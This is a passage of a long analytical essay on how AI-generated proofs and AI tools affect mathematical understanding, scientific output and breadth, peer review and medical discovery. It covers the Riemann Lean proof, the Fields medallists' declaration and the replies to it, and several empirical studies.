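A check covers only the Lean code, though, not any paper that comes with it. About 290 of OpenAI's October papers had Lean code, and by Buzzard's count the code for around 38 of them did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One of these papers claims to settle Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a lesser result from the same paper. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found that OpenAI's Lean proof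 for Navier–Stokes does not match its written proof. The result is still correct, but anyone who reads the written proof is studying a different argument from the one the computer checked.

### What the checks leave unexplained

A simple example shows the difference between checking a theorem and understanding it. The first *n* odd numbers add up to *n*², so 1 + 3 + 5 + 7 is 16, or 4². This can be proved by induction. If the rule holds for *n*, then adding the next odd number, 2*n* + 1, gives *n*² + 2*n* + 1, which equals (*n* + 1)², so the rule also holds for *n* + 1. Lean would accept this proof at once, but someone can follow every step and still not see why odd numbers have anything to do with squares.

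A picture proves the same theorem as the algebra and is easier to build on. Putting three tiles around two sides of a single tile makes a 2 × 2 square. Five more make a 3 × 3 square, and each new L-shaped border needs two more tiles than the last. Anyone who has seen this can extend it to cubes. Enlarging a cube from side *n* to side *n* + 1 takes 3*n*² + 3*n* + 1 small blocks, which cover three faces, fill in three edges and add a corner.

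Only one of the more than 175,000 files in the Riemann proof contained any comments, according to Jay. In *After the heroes*, McBurnett (2026) quotes Buzzard as saying of the result, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true".

Mathematicians understand some AI proofs better than others. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, the Fields Medal winner Terence Tao (2026) ranked three of the results announced on 20 November by how far people had "digested" them. The most digested was a proof by Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu that solutions to the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can blow up. They used AI heavily but wrote a paper that people could read.

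Next came Alpöge and Buckmaster's proof that the Navier–Stokes equations can blow up with no outside force. Experts had expected its strategy. They used a computer to build an approximate solution that repeats itself at smaller and smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. The paper still needed to be written up properly. The Riemann proof came last because it existed only in Lean. Tao's first impression was that it drew on the full power of modern number theory.

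All three results have Lean proofs, so they are equally secure, but mathematicians could learn far more from the Euler paper than from the Riemann code. Counting theorems per year would not measure this difference.

### Twelve days of digestion

People began to understand the Riemann proof almost immediately. Volunteers mapped the code and found that the final argument needed only 6.6% of it. The rest of the code built tools, many of them from established theories not yet in Mathlib. So some people already understand much of the mathematics in the 17 million lines, even if no single person understands all of it.

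The volunteers tried to shorten the code by automatically deleting whatever the final theorem did not use, but they could remove only about 8%, and what remained never compiled. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, released a complete rewrite. One edition has about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original, and an ordinary computer can build it in an hour or two. Another has about 300,000 lines and includes explanations for human readers. Jay estimated that the shorter edition would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages, but that estimate relied on a joke figure of 250,000 pages. Using 60,000 pages instead gives about 300.

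Rubinstein tried to write the argument out in the traditional language of number theory. With help from three AI models, he posted 164 pages the day after the release and 265 pages the day after that. His guide derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which limits the size of a weighted sum over powers of primes. It reduces this inequality to thirteen hypotheses and proves none of them outright, so readers can follow the outline but have to trust the Lean code for the hardest part.

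By 2 December Olga Holtz had a short derivation, which she posted as *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026). It follows the work of Alpöge, Sernau and Rubinstein, but she notes she has not derived the key arithmetic bound. So after twelve days the logical outline was fairly clear, but people still accepted the central estimate on the strength of computer checks.

This is quick by past standards. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture online in 2002 and 2003, and other mathematicians did not publish full accounts of it until 2006. AI helped people understand the new proof as well as find it, since Claude helped shorten it and Rubinstein used three models for his guide. But the Riemann hypothesis probably gets more attention than any other theorem, and most of OpenAI's 722 papers will not attract as much. When the number theorist Jack Thorne gave a talk about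 the proof in Cambridge, the audience packed the lecture theatre, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*.

### Problems as a proxy for understanding

Three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields Medalists published a declaration, which Tao posted as *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI could now solve major problems in many areas of mathematics, but argued that companies' push to solve such problems as a benchmark harms the field.

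They argue that the aim of mathematics is to understand shapes, numbers and natural phenomena. Nobody can measure understanding directly, so mathematicians judged progress by solutions to famous problems. Solving a problem that had been open for a century usually required a new idea. Others then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution until a graduate student could learn it from a textbook. As long as people had to understand a problem to solve it, rewarding solutions also rewarded understanding.

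AI breaks the link between solving a problem and understanding it, because a company can now produce a solution that nobody understands. The medallists warn that pursuing solutions for their own sake "may turn the tool against the primary goal". Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being reliable once people aim at it directly. For example, a school that teaches only to the exam can raise its marks while its pupils learn less.

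The declaration says that a solved problem no longer proves that anyone has understood something new, and the Riemann case supports this. Its bolder claim, that mass-producing solutions could "destroy fertile ground", needs a further argument, because a published proof does not stop anyone from thinking about the problem.

The medallists suggest several ways the harm could happen. Supervisors choose problems for students partly to develop their skills, and a student has less reason to struggle for two years with a problem that a machine might solve next week. Companies rush to announce results without a proper write-up or full credit to earlier work. The methods then stay hidden in the proof unless mathematicians volunteer to extract them, and those who do may get little credit.

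The philosophers Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede go further in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* (De Toffoli and Duede), arguing that a proof has to be something people can share and understand, so the AI proofs do not count. This is partly a dispute about the word "proof". On the usual definition, the Riemann hypothesis now has a proof, and mathematicians can rely on it. De Toffoli and Duede are right that something is missing, but it is clearer to call it "understanding" than "proof".

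### Nguyen, Doğan and Gowers reply

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks the medallists' objections will become less convincing over time. In *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but argues that standards of understanding change with the tools. Mathematicians once relied on geometric constructions and later accepted symbolic algebra and computer-assisted proofs. They also use theorems they have never fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, runs to thousands of pages by many people, more than any one mathematician can absorb.

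Nguyen is right that a theorem can be useful to people who do not understand it. In 1976 the computer scientist Gary Miller showed that a fast test for prime numbers never makes a mistake if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true. Alpöge's proof of the hypothesis immediately guaranteed that the test is always correct, without anyone having to read the Lean code. Mathematicians have proved many other results on the same assumption.

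But his comparison with the classification is weaker. No one person understood the whole classification, but each part had an author who could explain it to a colleague or repair it when someone found a gap. When Alpöge released the Riemann proof, parts of it had no such author. He said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Nguyen also compares the change to satellite navigation, which lets anyone find their position without expertise. Drivers can ignore how navigation works because there are engineers who understand it. This comparison will fit the Riemann proof better once some mathematicians understand each part of it.

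M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU in Munich, agrees that understanding matters more than results but blames mathematicians' own institutions. Departments count papers, journals compete for results, and committees judge young researchers by their publication lists. He finds it strange to build such a system and then blame machines for doing well in it. He is also unimpressed by the complaint that companies have different goals from mathematicians, since he thinks this should surprise nobody.

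His reply leaves most of the medallists' argument intact, because if institutions were already rewarding the wrong thing, faster machines make it more urgent to change the rewards. But it does mean that asking AI companies for restraint would not be enough, since universities would still reward proofs that anyone could now generate. Doğan also asks why people assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems without improving at the rest of mathematics. The speed with which Rubinstein produced his guide partly supports Doğan, though AI can write explanations much faster than anyone can read them.

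Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but did not sign. In *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (Gowers, 2026), he objects to the claim that problems are only a means to understanding. Some mathematicians do solve problems in order to understand, but he counts himself among a large group who want to understand so that they can solve problems. The declaration seems to treat this group's approach as wrong, whereas he thinks the field has benefited from having both. On his view, AI has taken over something that many people valued for its own sake, so mathematicians are losing satisfaction as well as knowledge, which is a larger loss than the declaration suggests.

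Gowers tells a story that helps to test the bolder claim. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began with the differences between successive cubes: 1, 7, 19, 37. The differences between those are 6, 12 and 18, and the next differences are always 6. He found by experiment that repeatedly taking differences of *n*th powers always leads to a constant, *n* × (*n* − 1) × … × 1. He did not prove the theorem, but having played with difference sequences, he understood them much better when he later met them at school.

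Leonhard Euler had already settled the case of cubes more than 200 years earlier. So a solved problem can still teach people a great deal, which counts against the idea that problems lose their value once they are solved. But Gowers did not know about Euler's proof, and he had no machine that could give him the answer in a minute. Teachers can still set solved problems if students are willing to work on them without looking up the answer. Research students are harder to protect in this way, because their careers depend on results that nobody else has.

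### Who will do the explaining

Somebody has to turn AI's proofs into mathematics that people can use, and graduate students and young researchers have traditionally done much of that work. Many of them now doubt that they have a future in the field. *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (2026), by Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff of MIT, surveyed 268 graduate students and postdocs at nearly 60 institutions. About 70% said their chance of staying in academic mathematics had fallen over the previous couple of months. Almost all respondents answered before OpenAI's release of 6 October, so the survey does not capture how they felt after that release or the Riemann proof.

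The respondents chose whether to answer, so the 70% may be too high. If worried people were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, the true share would be about 54%. The question was also about whether people's chances of staying had changed, so someone whose chance fell from 90% to 80% counts the same as someone who has decided to leave. The survey is good evidence that many young mathematicians felt discouraged in the autumn of 2026, but not of how many will leave.

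If many did go, the damage would be slow to appear. Suppose that careers last 35 years and that the number of people entering the field falls by 30% and stays there. The number of mathematicians would be only about 9% lower after ten years, and the full 30% drop would take 35 years. AI would keep producing theorems, so the loss would not show up in a count of results. Most of those missing would be people in their twenties and thirties, who have the most time to learn a new method. Once the older experts retired, fewer people would be able to tell which of the AI's results mattered, and training replacements would take a long time.

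Understanding would not have to shrink in proportion. Mathematicians who no longer race to prove theorems could spend more time explaining them, and AI tutors might help students learn faster. People who would never have taken an academic job might also study mathematics for pleasure, as chess gained players after computers became unbeatable. But amateurs rarely have years to spend on one difficult proof.

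### New rules and new rewards

Some mathematicians want to change what the field rewards. In a summer 2026 lecture, Tao proposed that his colleagues give less credit for proving something first and more for digesting proofs. He said the most valuable stage comes when a theorem gets "its right proof rather than its first proof" (quoted by McBurnett). Grant Sanderson, who makes popular mathematics videos, suggested in *If math is more than proof* (Sanderson, 2026) that new and compelling "motivated explanations" should earn the kind of academic credit that has gone to proofs of open problems.

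Explanations are harder to judge than proofs. Mathematicians relied on solved problems for so long partly because they nearly always agreed about whether a proof was correct. Referees may disagree about whether an explanation is illuminating, and AI can produce a fluent one that leaves out the difficult step. Sanderson's proposal would work only if universities paid experts to read explanations carefully, and those experts already have too much to read.

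STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, where researchers also prove theorems, has adopted experimental rules for its 2027 meeting. The organisers explained in *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026) that AI had made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Each author may now submit at most five papers. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both use AI.

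The video is meant to show that an author understands the paper, though an author could read out a script that an AI wrote. Publishing the names may be more effective, since few people want colleagues to see them attached to a paper they cannot discuss. The rules have not kept submissions down. The two previous meetings drew about 800 each, and the public list for 2027 showed 1,665 in November.

A group of theory faculty want to change hiring too, as Lance Fortnow reported in *How Will We Judge?* (2026). They ask committees to consider any works a candidate produced before July 2026 but no more than three from then onward, and to test how well the candidate understands them. Their proposal addresses Doğan's complaint more directly than the medallists did, because candidates would have much less reason to produce a fourth paper.

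The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of mathematicians have signed, reserves authorship for humans. OpenAI signs its papers as a company, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author. The declaration's rule would make a named person answerable for each result, but it cannot ensure that the person understands the proof.

Formal proofs could also become easier to learn from. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), seven specialists respond to calls to put all of mathematics into Lean as quickly as possible. They think a careful, coordinated effort could greatly expand what mathematicians can explore, and a careless one would probably do lasting damage. In the case of the Riemann proof, the original code and Sernau's readable edition prove the same five theorems, but a newcomer could learn something only from Sernau's edition.

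### How to tell whether understanding is catching up

The next step for the Riemann proof would be a written version in which someone proves Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses, or avoids needing them, without sending the reader back to Lean. A better sign of understanding would be a number theorist correctly predicting which step fails when one assumption changes, with Lean confirming the result. This would show that they understood more than the order of the steps. The best evidence would be new uses, since people often show that they have grasped an idea by applying it to a problem its inventor never considered, although they would now have to show that the AI did not do this for them.

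Famous theorems will probably pass these tests first, so they are a poor guide to the rest of the field. A better measure would be to draw twenty of OpenAI's October papers at random each year and count how many a mathematician outside the company can explain at a blackboard without notes.

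## AI tools across the sciences: more papers and narrower questions

Mathematicians can use Lean to check whether a proof is correct, but most scientists have no such test. A biologist's claim about a protein gains acceptance when other experts find the paper convincing and get similar results. If AI helps people write papers faster than others can judge them, a field could publish many more papers without learning much more.

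### What AI does for scientists' careers

*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2026) examined 41.3 million papers from 1980 to 2025 in biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. It left out computer science and mathematics, where many papers develop AI methods rather than apply them.

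The team trained a language model called BERT to recognise the use of AI from a paper's title and abstract. Twelve experts labelled 1,320 papers to test it. BERT's F1 score was 0.875 out of a maximum of 1. The score falls when a model misses AI papers or wrongly flags others. BERT found 310,957 AI papers, or 0.75% of the total. Many used older pattern-recognition techniques rather than chatbots. BERT could not detect AI use that the authors did not mention.

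Scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who did not, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used it became project leaders 1.37 years sooner.

These gaps greatly overstate what AI does for a career, partly because people who publish more have more chances to count as AI users. If 0.75% of papers used AI at random, a scientist with 30 papers would have a 20% chance of having at least one that used it, and a scientist with three papers would have a 2% chance, even if AI made no difference to either career. Scientists in rich laboratories may also publish more and get access to AI earlier.

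Hao and colleagues made a fairer comparison between 11,019 scientists who began using AI in the third year of their careers and 1,926 who had similar records up to then but never used it. By their tenth year, the AI users were publishing 9.61% more papers and receiving 24.45% more citations. Even this smaller advantage may not come entirely from AI, since early adopters may be more ambitious than their peers.

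### How much narrower AI research is

To measure breadth, the team used another language model to turn each paper's title and abstract into a point in a space with 768 dimensions, where papers on similar subjects lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers at random from a field, found the centre of the sample and measured the distance from there to the farthest paper:

breadth = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper i and c is the average position. They repeated this 1,000 times each for AI papers and other papers. The typical distance was 4.63% shorter for AI papers. AI papers were less spread out in all six disciplines and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

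Hao and colleagues compared equal samples of papers with and without AI, so the 4.63% figure doesn't measure how much science as a whole has narrowed. Papers without AI still make up more than 99% of the total. The figure is also a difference in distance in a 768-dimensional space, and there is no sensible way to convert it into a number of topics. Because the measure uses only the farthest paper in each sample of 1,000, one unusual paper can determine the result. A different measure, of how evenly papers are spread across topics, also showed that AI papers were more concentrated.

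Part of the difference may come from vocabulary. BERT identified AI papers by terms like "neural network" in their titles and abstracts, and the measure of breadth uses the same text. Papers chosen for mentioning electron microscopes would probably look narrow too.

The team also reported that AI reduced scientists' engagement with one another by 22%, measured by how often papers that cite the same original paper also cite each other. For example, ten papers citing the same original form 45 pairs. If nine of those pairs were linked by a citation when the original was an ordinary paper, about seven would be linked when it was an AI paper.

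Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that researchers crowd around popular problems without building on each other's work. But an AI paper may also provide a tool for people in many fields. A botanist and a cancer specialist who use the same image-recognition method have little reason to cite each other. The papers that cited an AI paper covered on average 3.46% more ground than those that cited an ordinary one, which fits the shared-tool explanation better than the crowding one.

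Other researchers have found cases where AI broadened research. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicted structures for proteins that nobody had examined in the laboratory. *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that basic research on these proteins then rose by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins with known structures, but found no such shift in early drug development. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) also links AI use to more novel research, although the effect depends on how scientists use it. So the narrowing that Hao and colleagues found is probably modest, and using AI does not inevitably cause it.

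### Faster writing and a lost sign of quality

Language models affect even scientists who don't use AI in their experiments, because anyone can use one to write. In *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025) studied 2.1 million preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. To detect AI use, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite abstracts from before 2023, identified how its word choices differed from the originals, and looked for the same differences in later abstracts. They then tracked each author's output before and after their first paper with signs of AI, and compared it with the output of similar authors who had no such paper.

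Output rose by 36.2% in an archive used mainly for physics, mathematics and computing, 52.9% in one for biology and 59.8% in one for the social sciences. Authors with Asian names at Asian institutions gained 43 to 89%, compared with 24 to 46% for authors with Caucasian names at institutions in English-speaking countries. AI seems to have helped most the researchers who found writing in English hardest. This benefits science if good researchers had been publishing less because of their English.

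These estimates may overstate the increases, though. A scientist who finishes three papers in one spring has three chances to trigger the detector that spring, so the apparent start of AI use will tend to coincide with a productive period. Kusumegi and colleagues acknowledge this problem and do not claim to have shown causation. Their data also end in June 2024, before much more capable models appeared.

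They found that among papers written without AI, those with longer words and sentences were more likely to appear in a peer-reviewed journal or conference, but among papers written with AI, they were less likely to. Reviewers' scores for 7,243 submissions to a machine-learning conference showed the same reversal. An editor can therefore no longer take sophisticated prose as a sign of careful work, though this does not prove that AI-assisted papers were worse on average.

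Language models also seem to have broadened what scientists read. After Microsoft added an AI chatbot to Bing in 2023, people arriving from Bing opened books at a 26.3% higher rate, compared with people arriving from Google. Authors who used AI also cited newer and slightly less famous work. These findings are compatible with Hao and colleagues' result, because a chemist can read more widely while still working on a popular problem.

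### Whether science had already slowed down

In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in July 2025 that the number of papers published each year had stopped tracking the rate of scientific progress long before AI. That number rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, but by the measures they reviewed, progress continued at the same rate or slowed. They suspect that the growth in papers is partly to blame. Scientists can read only so many papers, and universities reward them for publishing often, so a risky project that takes five years and yields one paper is bad for a career. If they are right, using AI to write more papers would make the problem worse. They compare this to adding lanes to a highway when a toll booth is causing the delay.

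Several lines of evidence point to a slowdown, and critics dispute most of them. For example, Bloom and colleagues estimate that the number of researchers has risen 20-fold since 1930 while the pace of technological progress has stayed about the same, so output per researcher has halved about every 21 years. They found similar declines in output per researcher in work on computer chips, crop yields and life expectancy.

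That conclusion depends on measuring progress in percentages. Going from one million transistors on a chip to two million counts the same as going from one billion to two billion, although the second adds a thousand times as many transistors. Researchers have also changed. The economists Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the rapid expansion of American research lowered researchers' average ability by 37 to 53%, because the most able people had already gone into it. This would explain output per person falling by roughly half, but not twentyfold.

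In *Ideas aren't getting harder to find*, the psychologist Mastroianni (2022) rejects the idea that scientists have already made the easy discoveries. People have often declared a field finished just before a revolution, as some did with physics in the 1890s. Narayanan and Kapoor agree and add that new tools keep opening new fields, such as genetics and computer science, where easy discoveries remain.

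Michael Park and colleagues reported that papers had become less disruptive, meaning less likely to replace the work they built on. Their index looks at later papers and uses the formula

CD = (F − B) / (F + B + R)

F is the number of later papers that cite the new paper but none of its references. B is the number that cite both, and R is the number that cite only the references. A score of 1 means that all of these later papers cite the new paper and none cite its references.

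Changes in citation habits can lower a paper's disruption score, and *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation* (2024) attributes this problem to longer reference lists. Suppose six later papers cite only the new paper, four cite both the new paper and its references, and ten cite only its references. The score is (6 − 4)/20, or 0.1. If three of the first six had longer reference lists that also included one of the new paper's references, the score would be (3 − 7)/20, or −0.2, even though the new paper's influence was the same.

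Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, found a more basic problem. Any cited paper with no recorded references automatically scores 1. A bug in the plotting software had hidden 972,161 papers with that score from Park's charts. Holst and colleagues checked 100 such papers and found that 93 had references that the database had missed. These omissions were more common for older papers, which made the past look more disruptive. Without the hidden papers, the decline almost disappeared for papers and shrank for patents.

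*Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness* (2025), a reply to this critique, reports that the critics' own regression still shows large declines. It also notes that the critics' data included Captain Underpants books, which nobody would expect to have references. Measures that do not use citations, such as analyses of papers' wording, also show a decline. The evidence for a decline therefore does not depend on Park's index alone, but the index is not a reliable measure of how large the decline is.

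Johan Chu and James Evans found that when a large field publishes more papers each year, its most-cited papers tend to remain the most cited. They think readers who cannot keep up fall back on well-known work, so new ideas rarely get enough attention to replace old ones. This fits Narayanan and Kapoor's argument. But a large field may also be a mature one, whose leading papers remain the most cited because they are right. Kusumegi also found that AI users cite work that is less famous, which suggests that AI could weaken this effect.

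Narayanan and Kapoor think the evidence clearly shows that progress per researcher and per dollar has fallen, but they are less sure that total progress has slowed. If there are twenty times as many researchers and each is a twentieth as productive, total progress stays the same.

### The case for AI as the remedy

In *A golden age of science is coming*, the economics writer Smith (2026) treats the same history as a reason for optimism. If progress slowed because each new idea took more researchers to find, AI could supply the researchers. Universities cannot produce ten times as many good scientists, but companies can build more chips and run more AI agents. Even if thousands of agents cannot solve one problem much faster together, they can work on thousands of different problems at once.

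Smith also expects AI to reduce what economists call the burden of knowledge. People spend decades learning what is known in a field, and by the time they reach its frontier they may have fewer original ideas. AI can read the whole literature quickly and show a young scientist where the frontier is. Smith admits that the medical and physics results he lists are preliminary, and he assumes that civilisation survives.

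Smith disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor mainly about what science lacks. Smith is right if it lacks people to do research, and Narayanan and Kapoor are right if it lacks people to read, test and judge the results. A survey of 637 American and British researchers by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech suggests that both shortages exist. The researchers said AI saved them about seven hours a week, but nearly half reported a growing backlog of untested hypotheses (Gamble, 2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*).

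A reader of *Could AI slow science?* objected that the essay was about AI like the language models of July 2025, whereas people who promise a century of progress in a decade have much more capable systems in mind. This objection is fair to raise against the essay's points about AI's mistakes, but it is weaker against the point about attention, because better AI would produce even more papers for people to read.

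### The pull of questions with plenty of data

AI models learn from examples, so they are more useful for questions on which scientists have already collected a lot of data. There are millions of medical scans, for instance, but few examples of how life began. Hao and colleagues used the frequency of words such as "dataset" as a rough measure of how much data each of 1,883 topics had. The correlation between this measure and AI use rose from 0.24 before 2015 to 0.36 from 2015 to 2022 and 0.43 since then. Part of the correlation may be circular, since AI papers are especially likely to mention datasets.

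They found no similar link with funding or with how often people had cited earlier work on a topic, so funders do not seem to be causing the concentration. The amount of data available cannot fully explain it, because AI papers covered a narrower range even among topics with similar amounts of data.

AI can also broaden the range of things scientists study. AlphaFold was trained on proteins with known structures and then predicted the structures of less-studied ones, which was possible because the same physical rules apply to both. But a model trained on hospital patients in rich countries may be of little use to doctors treating diseases that those hospitals rarely see.

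### Overloaded reviewers

Each extra paper needs reviewers, who are usually unpaid and have their own papers to write. If half of all scientists used AI and each of them wrote 50% more, submissions would rise by a quarter. Unless people spent more time reviewing, each paper would get a fifth less attention. With ten times as many papers, each would get a tenth of the attention papers get now.

Reviewers under pressure use the quality of a paper's writing as a shortcut for judging the research, but Kusumegi and colleagues found that this no longer works. They fear that editors will instead consider whether the author is famous or works at a well-known university. That would hurt the scientists who gained most from AI's help with English.

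Narayanan and Kapoor see one possible benefit. Some AI researchers already co-author close to 100 papers a year, and once anyone can do that, universities may have to stop judging people by how many papers they publish.

### Errors from misused tools

Running an AI tool takes less skill than noticing when it has gone wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor report that even before chatbots, errors in the use of machine learning affected more than 600 papers in 30 fields. A common mistake is to test a model on cases it was trained on, like letting students revise from the exam paper. Another group examined more than 400 papers on using AI to diagnose covid and found that none had produced a clinically useful tool.

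In many of the fields, most of the papers checked had errors. This does not show that most AI research is wrong, because people may have checked papers they already suspected. But ordinary peer review would miss many such errors, because reviewers rarely look at the code and often could not get it if they tried. Authors promised to share the data and code for 1,800 biomedical papers, but never did so for 93% of them.

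Errors do more damage when other researchers build on them. If a flawed paper reports that a blood test predicts a disease, several laboratories may spend years trying to improve the test. AI can also help find such errors, and projects such as Black Spatula already use it for this. AI could soon find them better than tired reviewers do, if authors share their code.

### Predicting without understanding

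In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett warned that scientists may mistake an AI tool's abilities for their own understanding. A doctor whose software predicts which patients will relapse may feel that she knows why they relapse. Similarly, scientists across a field may think they are exploring every plausible hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test, so they might not notice that their research has become narrower.

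Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate the danger with early astronomy. Astronomers who placed the Earth at the centre of the universe predicted the planets' movements very accurately by adding small circles, called epicycles, to their orbits. The sun-centred theory predicted the movements about as well, and it replaced theirs because it was simpler. AI might similarly keep a bad theory in use by making good predictions from it. In one experiment, a model trained on ten million planetary orbits predicted them very well without learning the law of gravity.

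But accurate measurement and prediction can also expose a bad theory. Johannes Kepler gave up circular orbits because they differed from Tycho Brahe's observations of Mars by eight minutes of arc, about a quarter of the width of the full moon. Whether AI helps or hinders understanding depends partly on whether researchers still want to explain the results.

The mathematician William Thurston recalled that early in his career he proved so many theorems about foliations, a way of dividing a space into layers, that people advised students to avoid the subject. Most researchers left, although he thought many interesting questions remained, and years later few people understood what researchers in the field had once known. The Fields medallists fear that AI will do the same to much of mathematics. In the natural sciences, Hao and colleagues found that teams using AI averaged 1.99 junior scientists,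 compared with 2.89 for other teams, so fewer young people may be learning a subject by working on it.

### A model of how shared knowledge could collapse

*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models how good AI advice could erode what a society knows. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge, such as how a disease works, and specific knowledge, such as what is wrong with one patient. A doctor who studies a case learns some of each, and the general part eventually reaches other doctors. If AI supplies the specific part, the doctor has less reason to study, and everyone else loses the general knowledge she would have produced.

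Shared knowledge changes from one period to the next according to

1/Xₜ₊₁ = 1/(Xₜ + kₜ) + Σ²

X is the accuracy of shared knowledge, k is what people's learning adds to it, and Σ² is how quickly the world changes and makes old knowledge out of date. If X is 1 and Σ² is 0.25, k has to be about 0.33 in each period just to keep X at 1. If AI causes people to learn half as much, X falls to about 0.90 in the next period and eventually to 0.74. In the full model X falls further, because specific facts are less useful to people who know less in general, so they study even less.

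If the AI is accurate enough and people respond strongly enough, shared knowledge falls to zero, and even excellent advice about individual cases becomes useless. This requires an elasticity above 4, meaning that a 10% fall in the reward for studying makes people study about a third less. With a weaker response, better AI reduces shared knowledge but does not eliminate it. Under mild conditions, improving AI advice beyond a certain accuracy makes people worse off in the long run, so Acemoglu and colleagues consider deliberately making the advice less precise. Better sharing of what people learn, however, always helps.

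The basic model fits everyday decisions better than research. It assumes that doctors, investors and programmers gain nothing from adding to general knowledge, but scientists get jobs and prizes for doing so. It also assumes that AI discovers no general knowledge, though AI would have to discover some to speed up science tenfold. When Acemoglu and colleagues changed the model to let AI generate general knowledge, the stock of it could still decline, but not to zero. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that the model has no overlapping generations, so no older experts can pass on what they know.

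Some evidence for the basic mechanism comes from outside research. Programmers used to post questions and answers on the website Stack Overflow, where anyone could read them, but activity there fell after people began asking chatbots instead. Each programmer may get a quicker answer from a chatbot, but the next person with the same problem cannot read it.

### If AI reviewed the papers and chose the questions

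If AI could review papers as well as a good human referee, reviewing would no longer be a bottleneck, because the number of reviewers could grow with the number of papers. Whether it can is still uncertain. Mathijs de Vaan, one of Kusumegi's co-authors, said in AIChE's *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) that the next step was to find out whether language models could identify better and more rigorous work. An AI reviewer could rerun an author's code and would not need to judge a paper by its prose. It would catch many errors in statistics and software, but it could not tell from a paper that someone had contaminated a sample.

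The pull towards questions with plenty of data might weaken or grow, depending on what the AI was built to do. A system that picked projects likely to earn citations quickly would send even more people to popular topics. In the University of Chicago's *The Thrill of Surprise*, Evans and his colleagues call for systems that look for surprises instead, and that help scientists make new observations as well as analyse old data. Even if an AI chose questions perfectly, someone would still have to collect the missing data, for example by building a telescope or gathering samples, and the backlog of untested hypotheses would probably get longer.

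Relying on the same few AI systems everywhere could narrow science in a new way. Human referees have different prejudices, so one journal may accept a paper that another rejects. If one AI system reviewed for every journal, an idea that it undervalued would be rejected everywhere. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a related result. In its model of how AI pools what people know, replacing several specialised systems with a single global one makes people's knowledge worse on at least one subject.

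Researchers would still think they understand more than they do, and this illusion could get worse. They learn a subject partly by deciding what to ask and by finding out why an answer is wrong. If AI did both, they would have to learn the subject some other way, and universities would have to pay them to do so.

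## Medicine: what earlier discoveries are worth and what holds them back

The case for faster discovery is strongest in medicine, because a cure can't help people who die before it arrives. Delay matters more to patients than the loss of understanding that worries mathematicians.

### The cost of waiting

Suppose a disease kills 600,000 people a year, roughly as many as malaria does, and a new treatment would halve the deaths. The treatment would save 300,000 lives in each year of use, so if it arrived five years sooner, it would save another 1.5 million.

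Slow adoption by clinics doesn't change the total, as long as adoption also starts and finishes five years sooner. But if the treatment has to wait for a factory that will open in 2035 either way, designing it earlier saves no additional lives. The number of years gained per life saved also varies widely. A child who survives malaria may gain sixty years, while a typical new cancer drug adds a few months.

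Economists have tried to value earlier discoveries across the whole economy. Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, imagine that a country stops all research for one year and then resumes the same projects. It saves a year's research spending, but every later advance arrives a year late, so people are slightly poorer in every future year. The benefit of each dollar of research is then

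benefit per dollar = (g / r) / (x / y)

Here g is the yearly growth in income per person (1.8% in the United States), r is the discount rate, which reduces the value of later benefits (5%), and x/y is the share of national income spent on research (2.7%). A permanent 1.8% rise in income is worth 36% of one year's income today. Dividing that by the 2.7% spent on research gives about $13 of benefit for each research dollar.

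Jones and Summers then correct for what this leaves out. If research takes ten years to pay off, the return falls from $13 to $8.10, and if it takes twenty years, to $4.90. Counting instead the cost of the new machines that put ideas to use lowers the $13 to between $4 and $5.30. Their cautious estimate is about $5, rising to $10 or even $20 if they include health gains or correct for errors in measuring inflation. By their figures, quicker adoption is also valuable in itself, since cutting the wait from ten years to five raises the return from $8.10 to $10.40.

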